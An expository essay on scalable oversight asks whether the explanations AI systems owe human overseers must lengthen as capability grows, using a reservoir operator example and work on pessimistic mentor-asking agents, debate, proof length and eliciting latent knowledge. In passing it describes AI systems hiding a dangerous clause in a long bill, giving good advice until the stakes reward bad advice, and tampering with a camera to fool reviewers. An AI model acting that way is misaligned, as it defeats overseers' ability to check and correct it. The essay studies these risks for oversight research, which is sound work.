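# Whether explanations for human overseers grow without limit as AI systems become more capable

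## What is being asked, and why the length of an explanation matters

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people approve, correct or refuse what an AI system proposes to do. Oversight is easiest when those people know at least as much about the matter as the system does. Supervising systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors is harder, and is called "scalable oversight". A system that has to justify a proposal must start from what its supervisor already accepts and lead step by step to the proposal. Whether the number of steps keeps rising as systems improve is an open question. It may level off if a few short statements can convey the facts that a decision depends on.

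For example, dam operators sometimes release water before a storm. This causes a small flood downstream and uses up stored water, but it makes room for the storm water and so lowers the chance of a much larger flood. Wilson, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations*, describe these as high-stakes choices that operators make within days or hours, weighing stored water against flood prevention and the safety of the dam.

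Suppose an AI system runs the reservoir and must ask a human operator before releasing water early. Successive versions of the system all ask to open the gates tonight, but for different reasons. Today's version asks because the weather service forecasts 200 millimetres of rain in three days, and the operator reads such forecasts every morning. Its successor asks when the forecast shows only moderate rain, because the soil upstream is so wet that nearly all the rain will run off into the lake. The operator needs a little hydrology to follow that. Some years later, the reason is a statistical link the operator has never heard of, between sea temperatures and storms that stall over the valley. Later still, the reason depends on quantities the system devised itself, which have no name in any textbook.

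### The terms

The operator is an overseer, the person or group who must approve, correct or refuse what an AI system proposes. The capability gap is how far the system exceeds the overseer on the task, measured where possible by a rating or test score. An explanatory step is one statement that the overseer can judge unaided, given what came before it. For an operator who can read the gauges, "The gauges upstream show saturated soil" is a single step. "The stalling index is above three" becomes a step only after earlier steps have established what the index measures and why anyone should rely on it.

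Explanation length is the smallest number of explanatory steps that brings the overseer to a well-founded decision at a stated error rate. The definition includes the error rate because an overseer who can accept one mistake in five needs far fewer steps than one who can accept only one in a thousand. The decision must be well-founded so that mere persuasion does not count. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a visible chain of reasoning can raise people's confidence in an AI system and their willingness to defer to it. It also describes a fallacy of composition, in which people see a system do well on a narrow task and infer that it is competent at neighbouring tasks that require untested abilities. How quickly an overseer agrees on those grounds does not measure explanation length.

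Inferential distance is the number of ideas and steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, describes the idea in the essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. Yudkowsky argues that in a hunter-gatherer band of at most 200 people, everyone has the same background knowledge. Someone who finds a new oasis only has to say where it is, because everyone already knows what an oasis is and why water is worth drinking. The conclusions of a modern science may be a hundred steps from anything that everybody accepts, but people still talk as if one step were enough. When a biologist tells a lay listener that evolution is the simplest explanation, the remark fails to persuade because the listener never learned why simplicity matters so much. Yudkowsky offers no data for the evolutionary part of this account, but the definition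 doesn't depend on it. An argument has to start from what its audience accepts, so each missing idea makes it longer.

Explanation length can be less than inferential distance because it includes only what an overseer needs to make a sound decision, not every step to the conclusion. The operator might decide well about the gates without ever understanding why storms stall. Much of the dispute is about how often overseers can decide well without following every step.

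### Four ways length could depend on the gap

The table shows four ways explanation length could depend on the capability gap, g. The figures are invented, and in each case the explanation starts at four steps when g is 1.

| Relation | Formula | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 | Gap 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 12 − 8/g | 4 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Linear | 4g | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Polynomial (here a square) | 4g² | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
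| Exponential | 2 × 2^g | 4 | 8 | 32 | 512 |

Only the levelling-off row belongs to the bounded regime, where explanation length stops rising for the decisions overseers face, however wide the gap gets. Its ceiling is 12 steps. The linear, polynomial and exponential rows belong to the growing regime, where length keeps rising with the gap, but they rise at very different rates. At one minute a step, an operator facing a gap of 8 would need about half an hour on the linear curve, more than four hours on the polynomial (squared) curve, and eight and a half hours on the exponential curve, and the storm may arrive before those eight and a half hours are up.

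At gaps of 1 and 2, the levelling-off, linear and exponential rows are identical, so results from an experiment that pairs people with systems only slightly better than they are could fit any of these curves. Ratings and test scores also have no natural unit, so an analyst can turn a straight line into an exponential curve by stretching or squeezing the scale. But rescaling cannot create or remove a ceiling as long as the new scale also has no upper limit, so whether length has a limit is a better-posed question than how fast it grows.

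Explanations in the bounded regime can still be too long for anyone to use, for example if the ceiling is ten million steps. If length instead grew by four steps with every doubling of the gap, it would have no ceiling but might never become a problem for an operator.

### Understanding, checking and deciding

How long an explanation needs to be depends on why someone asks for it. An operator who wants to understand why a storm will stall has to follow every step from what they already know to the conclusion, including the role of sea temperatures.

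An operator who wants only to check that a claim is correct may need no more than a certificate, which is an object that can be checked to confirm the claim without understanding why it is true. Suppose the system claims that its gate schedule keeps the lake below the top of the dam in each of 500 possible storms. The operator can run the schedule through the water agency's own simulator and look at the peak levels, without learning how the system found the schedule. This check is only as good as the simulator and the choice of storms. Mathematical proofs that a computer verifies line by line are a purer example of a certificate. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is meant to make checking possible where no such proof exists.

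Deciding what to do can take even less information. Suppose the early release does 2 million dollars of damage and the large flood would do 50 million. The release is then worth making if it lowers the chance of the large flood by more than 2/50, or 4 percentage points. The operator would make the same choice for a reduction of 5 points as for one of 30, and so only needs to know whether the reduction exceeds 4. This is a decision-relevant fact, meaning one that would change which option the overseer should choose, and it takes one line to state. The operator still needs grounds for believing it, which may be short or may depend on the sea temperatures again.

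### How many decisions, and how hard the hardest one is

An overseer's total work is the number of decisions multiplied by the steps each one takes. For AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, much of the current trouble comes from the number of decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who face hundreds of approval prompts in a session and switch on a mode that approves everything. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports in that study. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity regard "approval fatigue", in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them and the check stops working, as a core vulnerability.

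Fewer prompts would not make each decision easier. A request to run the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. This short prompt may call for a very long explanation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that a human in the loop is a solution only if that human can independently see into the loop.

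Theoretical work on agents that ask for help has mostly limited the number of requests too. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that can ask a mentor for help in an environment where some mistakes are permanent. They proved that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks both shrink to zero over time. The agent applies what it has learned to similar situations and asks only in unfamiliar ones. When it asks, the mentor shows what they would do in the current state. The theorem does not limit how much the mentor must learn before answering.

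A single figure for explanation length also hides how much the length varies between cases. If 99 requests in a year need 5 steps each and one needs 10,000, the median is 5 and the mean is about 105, and neither number helps the operator with the request that needs 10,000. Explanations could stay short for typical decisions while the worst case grew without limit. The worst case matters especially for a reservoir, because the operator has the least background for a storm outside anyone's experience.

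### An agent that asks when unsure

Explanation length matters directly for AI systems that act alone when confident and turn to a person when they are not. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives an exact design for such an agent, assuming unlimited computing power. The agent holds many world-models, each a hypothesis about what observations and rewards follow from its actions, and updates their probabilities with new evidence. It also holds hypotheses about how its mentor behaves. The mentor is a person, or a policy already known to be safe, that can choose an action for the agent.

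A number β between 0 and 1 sets the degree of pessimism. At each moment the agent collects its most probable world-models until their probabilities add up to more than β. It rates each plan by the worst outcome any of these models predicts, and picks the plan with the best rating. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one world-model and one mentor hypothesis at random, according to their probabilities, and computes how well the mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this result exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's plan by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

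In the reservoir example, suppose three world-models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.08. Under these models, an early release is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 respectively, and holding the water is worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. When β is 0.85, the agent considers only the two most likely models. The worst case for releasing is then 0.8, which is higher than the mentor's value of 0.7, so the agent releases the water without asking. When β is 0.95, the agent considers all three models. The worst case for releasing falls to 0.1, and holding becomes the better plan with a worst case of 0.3. The mentor's value is now 0.4 higher than that of the agent's best plan, so the agent asks whenever the random margin is below 0.4.

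Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent's long-run performance at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened and that a program can detect within set limits of time and memory. With probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(cw), the agent never causes such an event for the first time, unless the mentor chooses the action that does so. Here w is the initial probability of the true world-model, and the constant c relates that model to a variant that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward from then on. Past observations cannot distinguish the two models, because the event has never happened. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering the variant, assigns a worst-case value of zero to any plan that triggers the event, and either does something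 else or asks the mentor.

The proof requires only that the mentor's true behaviour be among the agent's hypotheses. To make it a safety result, Cohen and Hutter add the condition that the mentor can be trusted not to cause the catastrophe. Their mentor acts on the full history of what has happened, but the mathematics does not represent the work of explaining that history to the mentor. Assuming that a competent mentor is there to answer therefore also means assuming that this work has been done.

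This burden is arguably small, because the mentor only has to act and does not have to judge the agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions but are very unlikely to take it by accident, because it is so complicated. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, rely on the same point in a simpler design, which hands control to a mentor whenever the agent's predicted value drops below a fixed threshold. The mentor needs to know one safe action but does not need to recognise every catastrophic one. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, likewise have the agent fall back on a cautious default when overseers' scores for an action differ too much from their scores for that default.

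The argument works when a safe action exists and the mentor knows what it is. Unplugging a robot may be such an action. At the reservoir, either holding or releasing the water can flood the valley, and an operator who does not understand why the agent stopped has little basis for choosing. The theorem does not rule out a disaster here, because it expressly allows the mentor to cause one. The performance guarantee also weakens, because matching a confused mentor is a low standard. Ebtekar and Cohen raise a related worry that each mentor takes over a situation shaped by the earlier actions of other policies. A system that had safely kept the lake higher than any human would dare might lose confidence and hand over control at a water level no operator had ever managed.

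Caution can limit what an agent achieves even when its mentor can keep up with it. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent cannot reach outcomes that require superhuman performance if its mentors cannot reach them. In an informal post, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become particularly superhuman. *Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later essay, concedes that an agent cannot act at all if every action has a plausible bad outcome, though examples of harmless actions can let it act. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which builds on a pessimistic imitator of human behaviour, lists a continuing need for human oversight as a possible drawback.

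An overseer's lack of knowledge also affects when a system should ask for permission. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) analyses a perfectly rational human and an AI assistant who want exactly the same thing but see different facts. In one example, the human knows which of two operating systems a computer runs, and the assistant knows which one a file-deleting program is compatible with. If the assistant always waits for permission, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs the older type of program without asking and waits only with the newer type, the average rises to 1.75.

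Garber and colleagues also proved that an assistant that can pass on everything it observes does no worse by always deferring. When it can pass on only part of what it observes, one extra available message can, in some games, turn an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does. They count communication as full when there are at least as many possible messages as possible observations. Ten yes-or-no statements can distinguish 1,024 situations, so a short explanation could be enough, but only for an operator who already understands what each statement means.

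## The view that explanations must keep growing

Ten yes-or-no statements can guide an operator who already knows what each one means, but people who expect explanations to keep growing think that more capable systems will increasingly rely on ideas the operator has never met. Explaining one such idea requires others that may be just as unfamiliar, so the number of ideas to learn may grow faster than anyone can learn them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy have argued informally that advanced systems will reach conclusions people cannot follow. The formal support comes from complexity theory, the study of how many steps computations take, and from proof theory, the study of proofs as mathematical objects.

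### Solutions that people would not recognise

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an AI system uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot predict precisely what it can and cannot do there. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the chessboard for a novice, who cannot imagine every move it might play, but it is containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it will not knock over the board. Even a perfect player is containable in a very small domain such as tic-tac-toe, where it can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. But every game and every computer is part of a far more complicated real world, where a program that escaped onto the internet could, for example, pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

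In the strong form, the system knows facts that people do not, and uses them to devise strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. Yudkowsky imagines people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They could understand why running river water over nearby surfaces would help, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not look like a good solution to them because they don't know the facts that explain why it works.

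Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes two reasons to expect the strong form from AI systems. The first is that some domains are rich and only partly known. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and the tricks that exploit it have often come as a surprise. The second is that 10th-century society could not have contained 20th-century society, although their people were biologically the same, and the present generation has no special reason to think it has found the true laws of the universe. The paper also gives the opposing argument that some domains are well understood, so that chemists, for example, can be confident that no system, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

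The same paper has a short proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The proof concerns prediction, which Yampolskiy distinguishes from explanation. A chess novice who would never have found a queen sacrifice can often follow the checkmate once someone plays it out.

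Yudkowsky's air conditioner example assumes that nobody runs the machine and nobody explains how it works. If someone runs it, the householders can feel the cold air. An outline of the explanation takes four sentences. Some liquids boil away even in a cool room. A boiling liquid takes heat from whatever it touches, much as drying sweat cools the skin. Squeezing the vapour turns it back into a liquid, which releases the heat. A pump that squeezes the vapour outdoors therefore carries heat out of the house. The householders would need a demonstration of each point, and a good deal more explanation of the motor. Still, the example shows only that people need some explanation before they can recognise what the machine does. For explanations to keep getting longer, successive systems must also rely on facts further and further from what people know. The historical argument makes that plausible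 but doesn't indicate how quickly it would happen.

### Decisions that nobody can explain completely

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines a decision as unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible, and as incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligent system working in new and unrestricted domains will make some decisions of both kinds, but grants that narrow systems, such as a tic-tac-toe player, can be fully explainable.

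One of the paper's examples is a mortgage lender whose neural network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing every fact and every network weight would just copy the network, and would not help anyone understand it. Naming only the one or two most important facts would leave out some 98 others that contributed, and a decision based on the top two alone might have been different.

Yampolskiy generalises this by comparing explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file while keeping every detail recoverable. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no lossless method can shorten them all. By analogy, some decisions have no complete explanation that is simpler than the system that made them. A system could restrict itself to decisions that have simpler explanations, but it would sometimes have to reject the best decision, and doing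 so could itself be unsafe.

The paper also treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program might justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three reasonable replies at each of the 11 turns before mate, the full proof covers 3^11 = 177,147 lines of play. People can keep about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might keep a trillion. Yampolskiy concludes that some explanations will be too long to survey or too complex to understand, and predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, a score nobody has ever reached.

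Much of the case for this view depends on requiring explanations to be completely accurate. An overseer needs enough information to make a well-founded decision, which can be less than a full copy of the system's reasons. Suppose the lender's network adds up points and approves any total above 50. If income and repayment history contribute 80 points, and the other 98 facts together can subtract at most 20, those two statements prove that the network's rule requires approval. If income and repayment history contribute only 55, the other facts could change the decision, and the overseer needs the long explanation again.

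The compression argument also has little to do with the capability gap. Yampolskiy notes that the problem remains when one AI system explains itself to another, so the argument cannot show that explanations lengthen as the gap widens. The paper's argument from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem cannot show this either. If decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation, because some true conjectures have no proof. But the AI system would have no proof of such a conjecture either, so it must have made its decision on other grounds, which it could report.

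Limits on memory and attention do affect the gap. Yampolskiy compares people to simple machines that cannot recognise languages that more powerful machines can, but accepts that the difference is practical and would vanish if people had infinite time. The claim that no explanation exists then becomes a claim that the explanation takes too long, and complexity theory has tools for estimating how long it would take.

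### Turning an AI system's steps into human steps

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, consider the objection that people may be unable to break some AI computations into steps they can judge. They answer with the extended Church-Turing thesis, the assumption that a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Because human judgement and the AI system's work are both computations, a series of steps that people can judge can reproduce the AI system's computation, and the number of steps grows only as some power of the original number.

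This rules out the strongest kind of incomprehensibility, but a polynomial slowdown can still be too large to be practical, as in Brown-Cohen and Irving's example of n^100. The table compares n^100 with two mild slowdowns.

| Steps taken by the AI system (n) | Human steps at n² | Human steps at n³ | Human steps at n^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | about 10^30 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10^100 |
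| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10^200 |

If a person needed n^100 steps to follow an n-step argument by the AI system, even a two-step argument would take about 10^30 steps, too many for anyone to complete. A person who had taken one step every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^18.

The harder case involves learning. Suppose that a full justification of some answer has about as many steps as there are words in a language model's entire training set. During training, the model may have learned a heuristic that takes only the hundredth root of that number of steps. For a training set of ten trillion words, the hundredth root is about 1.35, so the model answers almost at once, constant factors aside. A person checking one step of the full justification per second would take more than 300,000 years. One reader of the post said that "I learnt this from many relevant examples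 in the training data" seems a central sort of argument, and gave translation learned from text in a single language as one of the worst cases.

At the reservoir, such a system might process a pressure map and request permission to open the gates. If the operator asks why, the full answer is a pattern spread across every storm in the record. Brown-Cohen and Irving study debate as a way to handle such cases, but they acknowledge that their proven methods don't help when the human version of a computation is too complex to produce and the AI version is not. Splitting the argument recursively and following only one branch would help if it weren't for obfuscated arguments, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also treats as a serious weakness of recursive debate.

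This reasoning does not establish the growing regime. Step-by-step simulation shows that an explanation need be no longer than the simulation, but a shorter one may be possible. For example, an operator who checks a gate schedule on the water agency's simulator does not have to replay the schedules that the system tried and rejected. For the learned heuristic, a few lines reporting a good record on storms outside the training data might justify trust, at least for similar storms. The figure of n^100 is illustrative, and Brown-Cohen and Irving do not claim that any real task requires that much computation.

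The number n in the argument counts the AI system's own reasoning steps, not the capability gap. If more capable systems take more steps, human explanations will get longer too, even if the power of n stays fixed. But training can shorten a system's reasoning by replacing a long deliberation with a quick heuristic. The human justification then stays as long as it was, so it becomes longer relative to the system's reasoning.

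### What happens without lemmas

Unlike the simulation argument, proof theory has theorems showing that some proofs must be long. These theorems concern lemmas, which are statements that a mathematician proves once and then uses to prove other statements.

Logicians represent the use of a lemma by a rule called "cut", which Aryal (2026) describes in *Studying proof data with proof theory*. One proof establishes a statement A, another uses A as an assumption to reach a conclusion C, and the cut rule joins them into a proof of C that no longer assumes A. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that, in the standard systems of logic, a mechanical procedure called cut elimination turns any proof with cuts into a proof without them. Apart from substitutions for variables, every formula in a cut-free proof is part of the statement to be proved. A cut-free proof is therefore a reasonable model of an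 explanation for someone who will not accept any new concepts.

Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed that removing cuts from a proof can make it vastly longer. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak 1998) states that no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2^n or 2^(2^n), can bound the increase.

Pudlak's proof uses an example in which certain whole numbers are called "small". The assumptions are that 0 is small, and that whenever a number is small, the next one is too. The task is to prove that 65,536, which is 2^(2^(2^2)), is small. Without lemmas, the only way is to apply the second assumption 65,536 times, once for each number on the way up.

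Lemmas provide a shortcut. Call x a "safe jump" if adding 2^x to any small number always gives another small number. Zero is a safe jump, because adding 2^0 = 1 just moves to the next number. If x is a safe jump, so is x + 1, because adding 2^(x+1) is the same as adding 2^x twice. Safe jumps therefore have the same two properties that were assumed of small numbers. If x is a safe jump, 2^x is also small, because it equals 0 + 2^x. This argument takes a handful of lines, and it can be repeated with safe jumps in place of small numbers. Each repetition adds another exponential to the numbers within reach. Adding one more 2 to the tower therefore takes one more round of lemmas, whereas without lemmas it raises the number of applications from 65,536 to 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits.

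Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, gives a specific formula with a similar contrast. It has a proof of at most 253 lines when cuts are allowed, but a proof by resolution, a method that automatic theorem provers use and that works only on simple clauses, needs at least 10^19,200 clauses.

Pudlak also states an upper limit on the height of the tower. The number of stacked exponentials is at most proportional to the logical depth of the formulas in the original proof, which is roughly how many layers of "and", "if", "for every" and "there is" they contain. Logically simple lemmas therefore cannot produce the most extreme growth. The definition of a safe jump adds a "for every" and an "if" to the definition of a small number, and each further round adds more layers.

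Kurt Gödel found a related effect in 1936, now known as the speed-up theorem. Adding one new assumption to a mathematical theory can make some proofs vastly shorter, even for statements the old theory could already prove. In the modern version that Pudlak presents, due to Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski, the theory contains basic arithmetic and cannot prove the new axiom A. Then no computable function of the new proof's length puts a limit on the length of the old one. Suppose such a function existed. For any statement S, "A or S" follows almost immediately from A, so it has a short proof in the enlarged theory. The function would then limit how long a proof in the old theory could be, and a computer could find out whether one exists by trying every proof up to that length. The computer could therefore decide whether S follows from the old theory together with "not A", but no method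 can do this for every S.

A system that accepts a principle its overseer does not share could thus have a one-page argument whose translation into the overseer's own principles is longer than anyone could calculate in advance. If the overseer adopts the principle, one page is enough. Pudlak mentions a simple and intuitively correct axiom of this kind, which states that standard set theory is consistent. However, the overseer's existing principles cannot prove the new one, or it would not be new. The system has to argue for it in some other way, and that argument may be long or may fail.

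### 390,625 steps or 40

An explanation can become very long without lemmas, which are explained once and then reused. Suppose a system's conclusion depends on five ideas that the operator does not know, each of these depends on five more, and so on for eight levels, until the explanation reaches things the operator does know. If the system explains each idea again every time it comes up, the bottom level alone has 5^8 = 390,625 steps. At one minute a step, that is about 6,500 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

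Suppose each level contains only five different ideas, and everything on the level above draws on the same five. If the system teaches each idea once and the operator remembers it, the explanation takes 5 × 8 = 40 steps, or 40 minutes. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a similar structure, in which each AI system's answers break down into questions for the next weaker system, with a human judge at the bottom. Writing out every level in full takes on the order of t^k steps, where t is the number of steps at each level and k is the number of levels.

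The difference between 390,625 and 40 is entirely repetition. The explosion therefore happens only if the listener cannot keep and reuse lemmas, or if the subject's ideas hardly overlap. Human learners do keep lemmas. People who can multiply don't go back to counting on their fingers each time, so cut-free proofs are a poor model of how people explain things to each other.

Explanations that reuse lemmas still grow, but linearly. If a more capable system adds a ninth level, the full expansion grows from 390,625 steps to 1,953,125, while the version with reuse grows from 40 to 45. Each further level adds another 5 steps, so the explanation keeps growing as long as better systems keep adding levels. Someone can therefore believe that explanations must keep growing without believing that they grow exponentially. But linear growth is a less urgent problem, since an overseer might manage 45 steps,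 or 450, without much trouble.

### Too many lemmas and too little time

Defenders reply that real overseers are more like the forgetful listener than the perfect one. The first difficulty is memory, which Pudlak compares to the blackboard in a lecture. The lecturer has to leave each lemma on the board until its last use, so the memory a proof requires is the size of the smallest board it fits on. An overseer who can hold seven items in memory can follow only proofs that fit on a small board.

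But overseers can write things down, and a result in the same chapter suggests how much that helps. The obvious way to rewrite a proof so that it uses each line only once is to repeat whole branches, which can make it exponentially longer. In the usual systems of logic, a better method lengthens it only polynomially. Each line restates, in one compound statement, everything established so far, roughly as a person with a poor memory would use a notebook.

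Time is a harder problem to solve. The 40 steps took 40 minutes because the example allowed one minute for each. An operator may well be able to check "Saturated soil cannot absorb more rain" in a minute. But most operators would need a course of study to learn the statistics for judging a link between sea temperatures and stalled storms. That course counts as many steps by the definition used here, and the storm arrives in three days. An operator could learn the statistics beforehand, but only if someone knew which lemmas would be needed. Experiments are also needed to find out how well people learn concepts from stronger systems.

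The number of lemmas could also be very large. If every idea in the example rests on five others that no other idea uses, even an operator with perfect memory has to learn 5 + 25 + 125 and so on up to the eighth level, or 488,280 ideas in total. The length of explanations therefore depends on how much the ideas behind a system's conclusions overlap.

In human mathematics they overlap enormously. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) studied MathLib, a library of human-written definitions and theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. For each of about 464,000 items, they measured the length as written and the length after replacing every reference with its full definition or proof, down to primitive symbols. They also counted the layers of earlier items that each item rests on. The fully expanded length roughly doubles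 with each layer. The deepest items have about 300 layers, and the longest expands to some 10^104 symbols. Yet the length as written hardly changes with depth, with medians of roughly 50 to 120 tokens (words or symbols) both near the bottom and near the top.

These figures are a real counterpart to 390,625 and 40. At 100 tokens an item, the whole library is about 46 million tokens. Nobody will read all of that before making a decision, but it contains everything needed to state and prove an item that has 10^104 symbols when fully expanded.

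Aksenov and colleagues also model mathematically when abbreviations help, and their model gives defenders of this view a better argument than human forgetfulness does. In one version, the order of symbols does not matter, as with tally marks, and a few abbreviations shorten strings a great deal. With names for ten, a hundred, a thousand and so on, writing a million takes a few symbols instead of a million marks. In the other version, order matters and no two different strings are equivalent, as with arbitrary sequences of letters. There, even a fairly generous supply of abbreviations shortens the worst strings only by a constant factor. To do better, the number of abbreviations has to grow exponentially with the length of the strings they stand for. An overseer who had to explore a subject like that would gain little from learning lemmas, because no manageable set would cover it.

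The MathLib data fit the first version, but this is partly a result of selection. Aksenov and colleagues argue that human mathematics is a tiny part of all the mathematics that follows from the axioms, and that it differs from the rest because it can be compressed. People have limited storage for new concepts, so they work where a few definitions are enough. A system with far more storage could work productively where people cannot, and its reasons might then depend on a million special facts with no short summary. Aryal reports that AI-written formal proofs use less of the compression available to them than human proofs do, but this also means that someone could shorten them.

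*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even AI agents a billion times faster than people will have to keep to compressible paths, because they too cannot handle a proof of 10^100 steps. It proposes that such agents seek out compressible developments, which are likely to be the most fruitful and the easiest to explain. This limit on proof length rules out the most extreme lengths in the theorems on cut elimination, because a system cannot have reached its own conclusion by such a route. It still allows arguments far too long for people to follow. If a person can work through a million steps in a career, an agent a billion times faster can work through 10^15 in the same time, so an argument that is ordinary for the agent could be impossible for its overseer to work through.

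### Worst cases and ordinary decisions

The theorems about long proofs show that statements with very long proofs exist, but not how common they are. For a tower of exponents of any height, some statement's shortest cut-free proof is at least as long as the tower's value, and every new axiom shortens the proofs of some statements beyond any computable limit. Pudlak similarly notes that because no algorithm can decide which formulas of first-order logic have a proof, no computable function of a formula's length can limit the length of its shortest proof. A one-line claim may therefore need a proof of any length.

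The statements that logicians have found are far from everyday concerns such as running a reservoir. Pudlak wrote in 1998 that researchers could prove lower limits on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems of logic. They could not even show that the four-colour theorem had no short proof, though its only known proofs were very long. Many of the artificial statements are about proofs themselves, such as the claim that a theory has no proof of a contradiction shorter than some huge number of symbols.

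The argument from compression does include a figure for how rarely strings compress well. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of binary digits can be shortened by 11 digits or more. But this figure applies to strings picked at random with equal chances, whereas the decisions that reach an overseer come from things like weather, soil and budgets, where regularities are common. Nobody has shown that the reasons behind those decisions resemble random strings.

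Ordinary frequencies are a poor guide when the AI system has a reason to avoid scrutiny, because it can then choose which cases the overseer sees. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of Robert Moses, an unelected official who drafted New York State laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, without the legislators who sponsored and passed them realising it. They suggest that very knowledgeable lawyers would have to read and check all of a bill written by a language model before trusting it. A system that behaved like Moses could deliberately make the one dangerous clause depend on as many others as it liked, so that the explanation would be long even if the law's purpose were simple.

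## The view that a decision needs only a short explanation

People who expect explanations to stay short focus on the decision rather than the reasoning behind it. A reservoir operator, for example, can set the gates to only so many positions, however much the AI system knows about sea temperatures. On this view, better systems may reason at far greater length about the same few choices, but the facts that settle each choice remain few and familiar.

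### Three bits for eight options

Suppose the gates have eight settings. Three yes-or-no answers, or three bits, are enough to pick one, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A trainee hydrologist and a system far beyond any human expert would each need three bits. Picking one of k options takes log₂ k bits, so a choice among a million takes only about 20. A more capable system may propose unlisted options, but doubling the list adds only one bit. The operator also has to learn what a new option does, which takes longer than naming it.

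However, a faulty or dishonest system can send the same three bits as a good one, and an operator who simply obeys them has not made a well-founded decision. The rest of an explanation gives the operator reasons to believe that the recommended setting is right, so its length depends mostly on how much trust the operator still lacks.

A track record is one source of trust. A system whose advice is wrong one time in five has less than a 5 per cent chance of making 14 correct recommendations in a row. Ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand to the same standard takes a run of about 3,000. The length of the run needed depends on the error rate, not on the capability gap. After 3,000 good releases, "Setting 5" may be all the operator needs to hear. But a record is weak evidence about unfamiliar decisions, and it offers little protection against a system that gives good advice until the stakes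 are high enough to make bad advice worthwhile.

### Asking about the diamond instead of the plan

The operator could also ignore how the system chose a setting and ask what will happen if the gates open. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this approach with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system operates a lot of equipment to protect a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted picture people like best. People judge the picture because they can follow only a few of the sequences, and many are far too complicated.

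A plan can produce a perfect picture by tampering with the camera or by replacing the diamond with a fake. Christiano and colleagues argue that the prediction model must in some sense contain information about the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict the camera's output so accurately. They would therefore like to ask it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The answer is a single bit about a physical fact, and anyone who hears "no" can reject the plan without learning how the tampering works.

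This is perhaps the clearest case for the bounded regime. The methods of theft and defence could become more ingenious while the question and its answer stayed the same length. For the reservoir operator, the question might be "Will water enter any house in the valley?"

The hard part is getting an honest answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine training an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions using what the prediction model has computed. People can only supply training answers for situations they understand, but the reporter must also answer honestly in situations they don't. The prediction model may also represent the world in unfamiliar terms. For example, it might record what occupies each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country".

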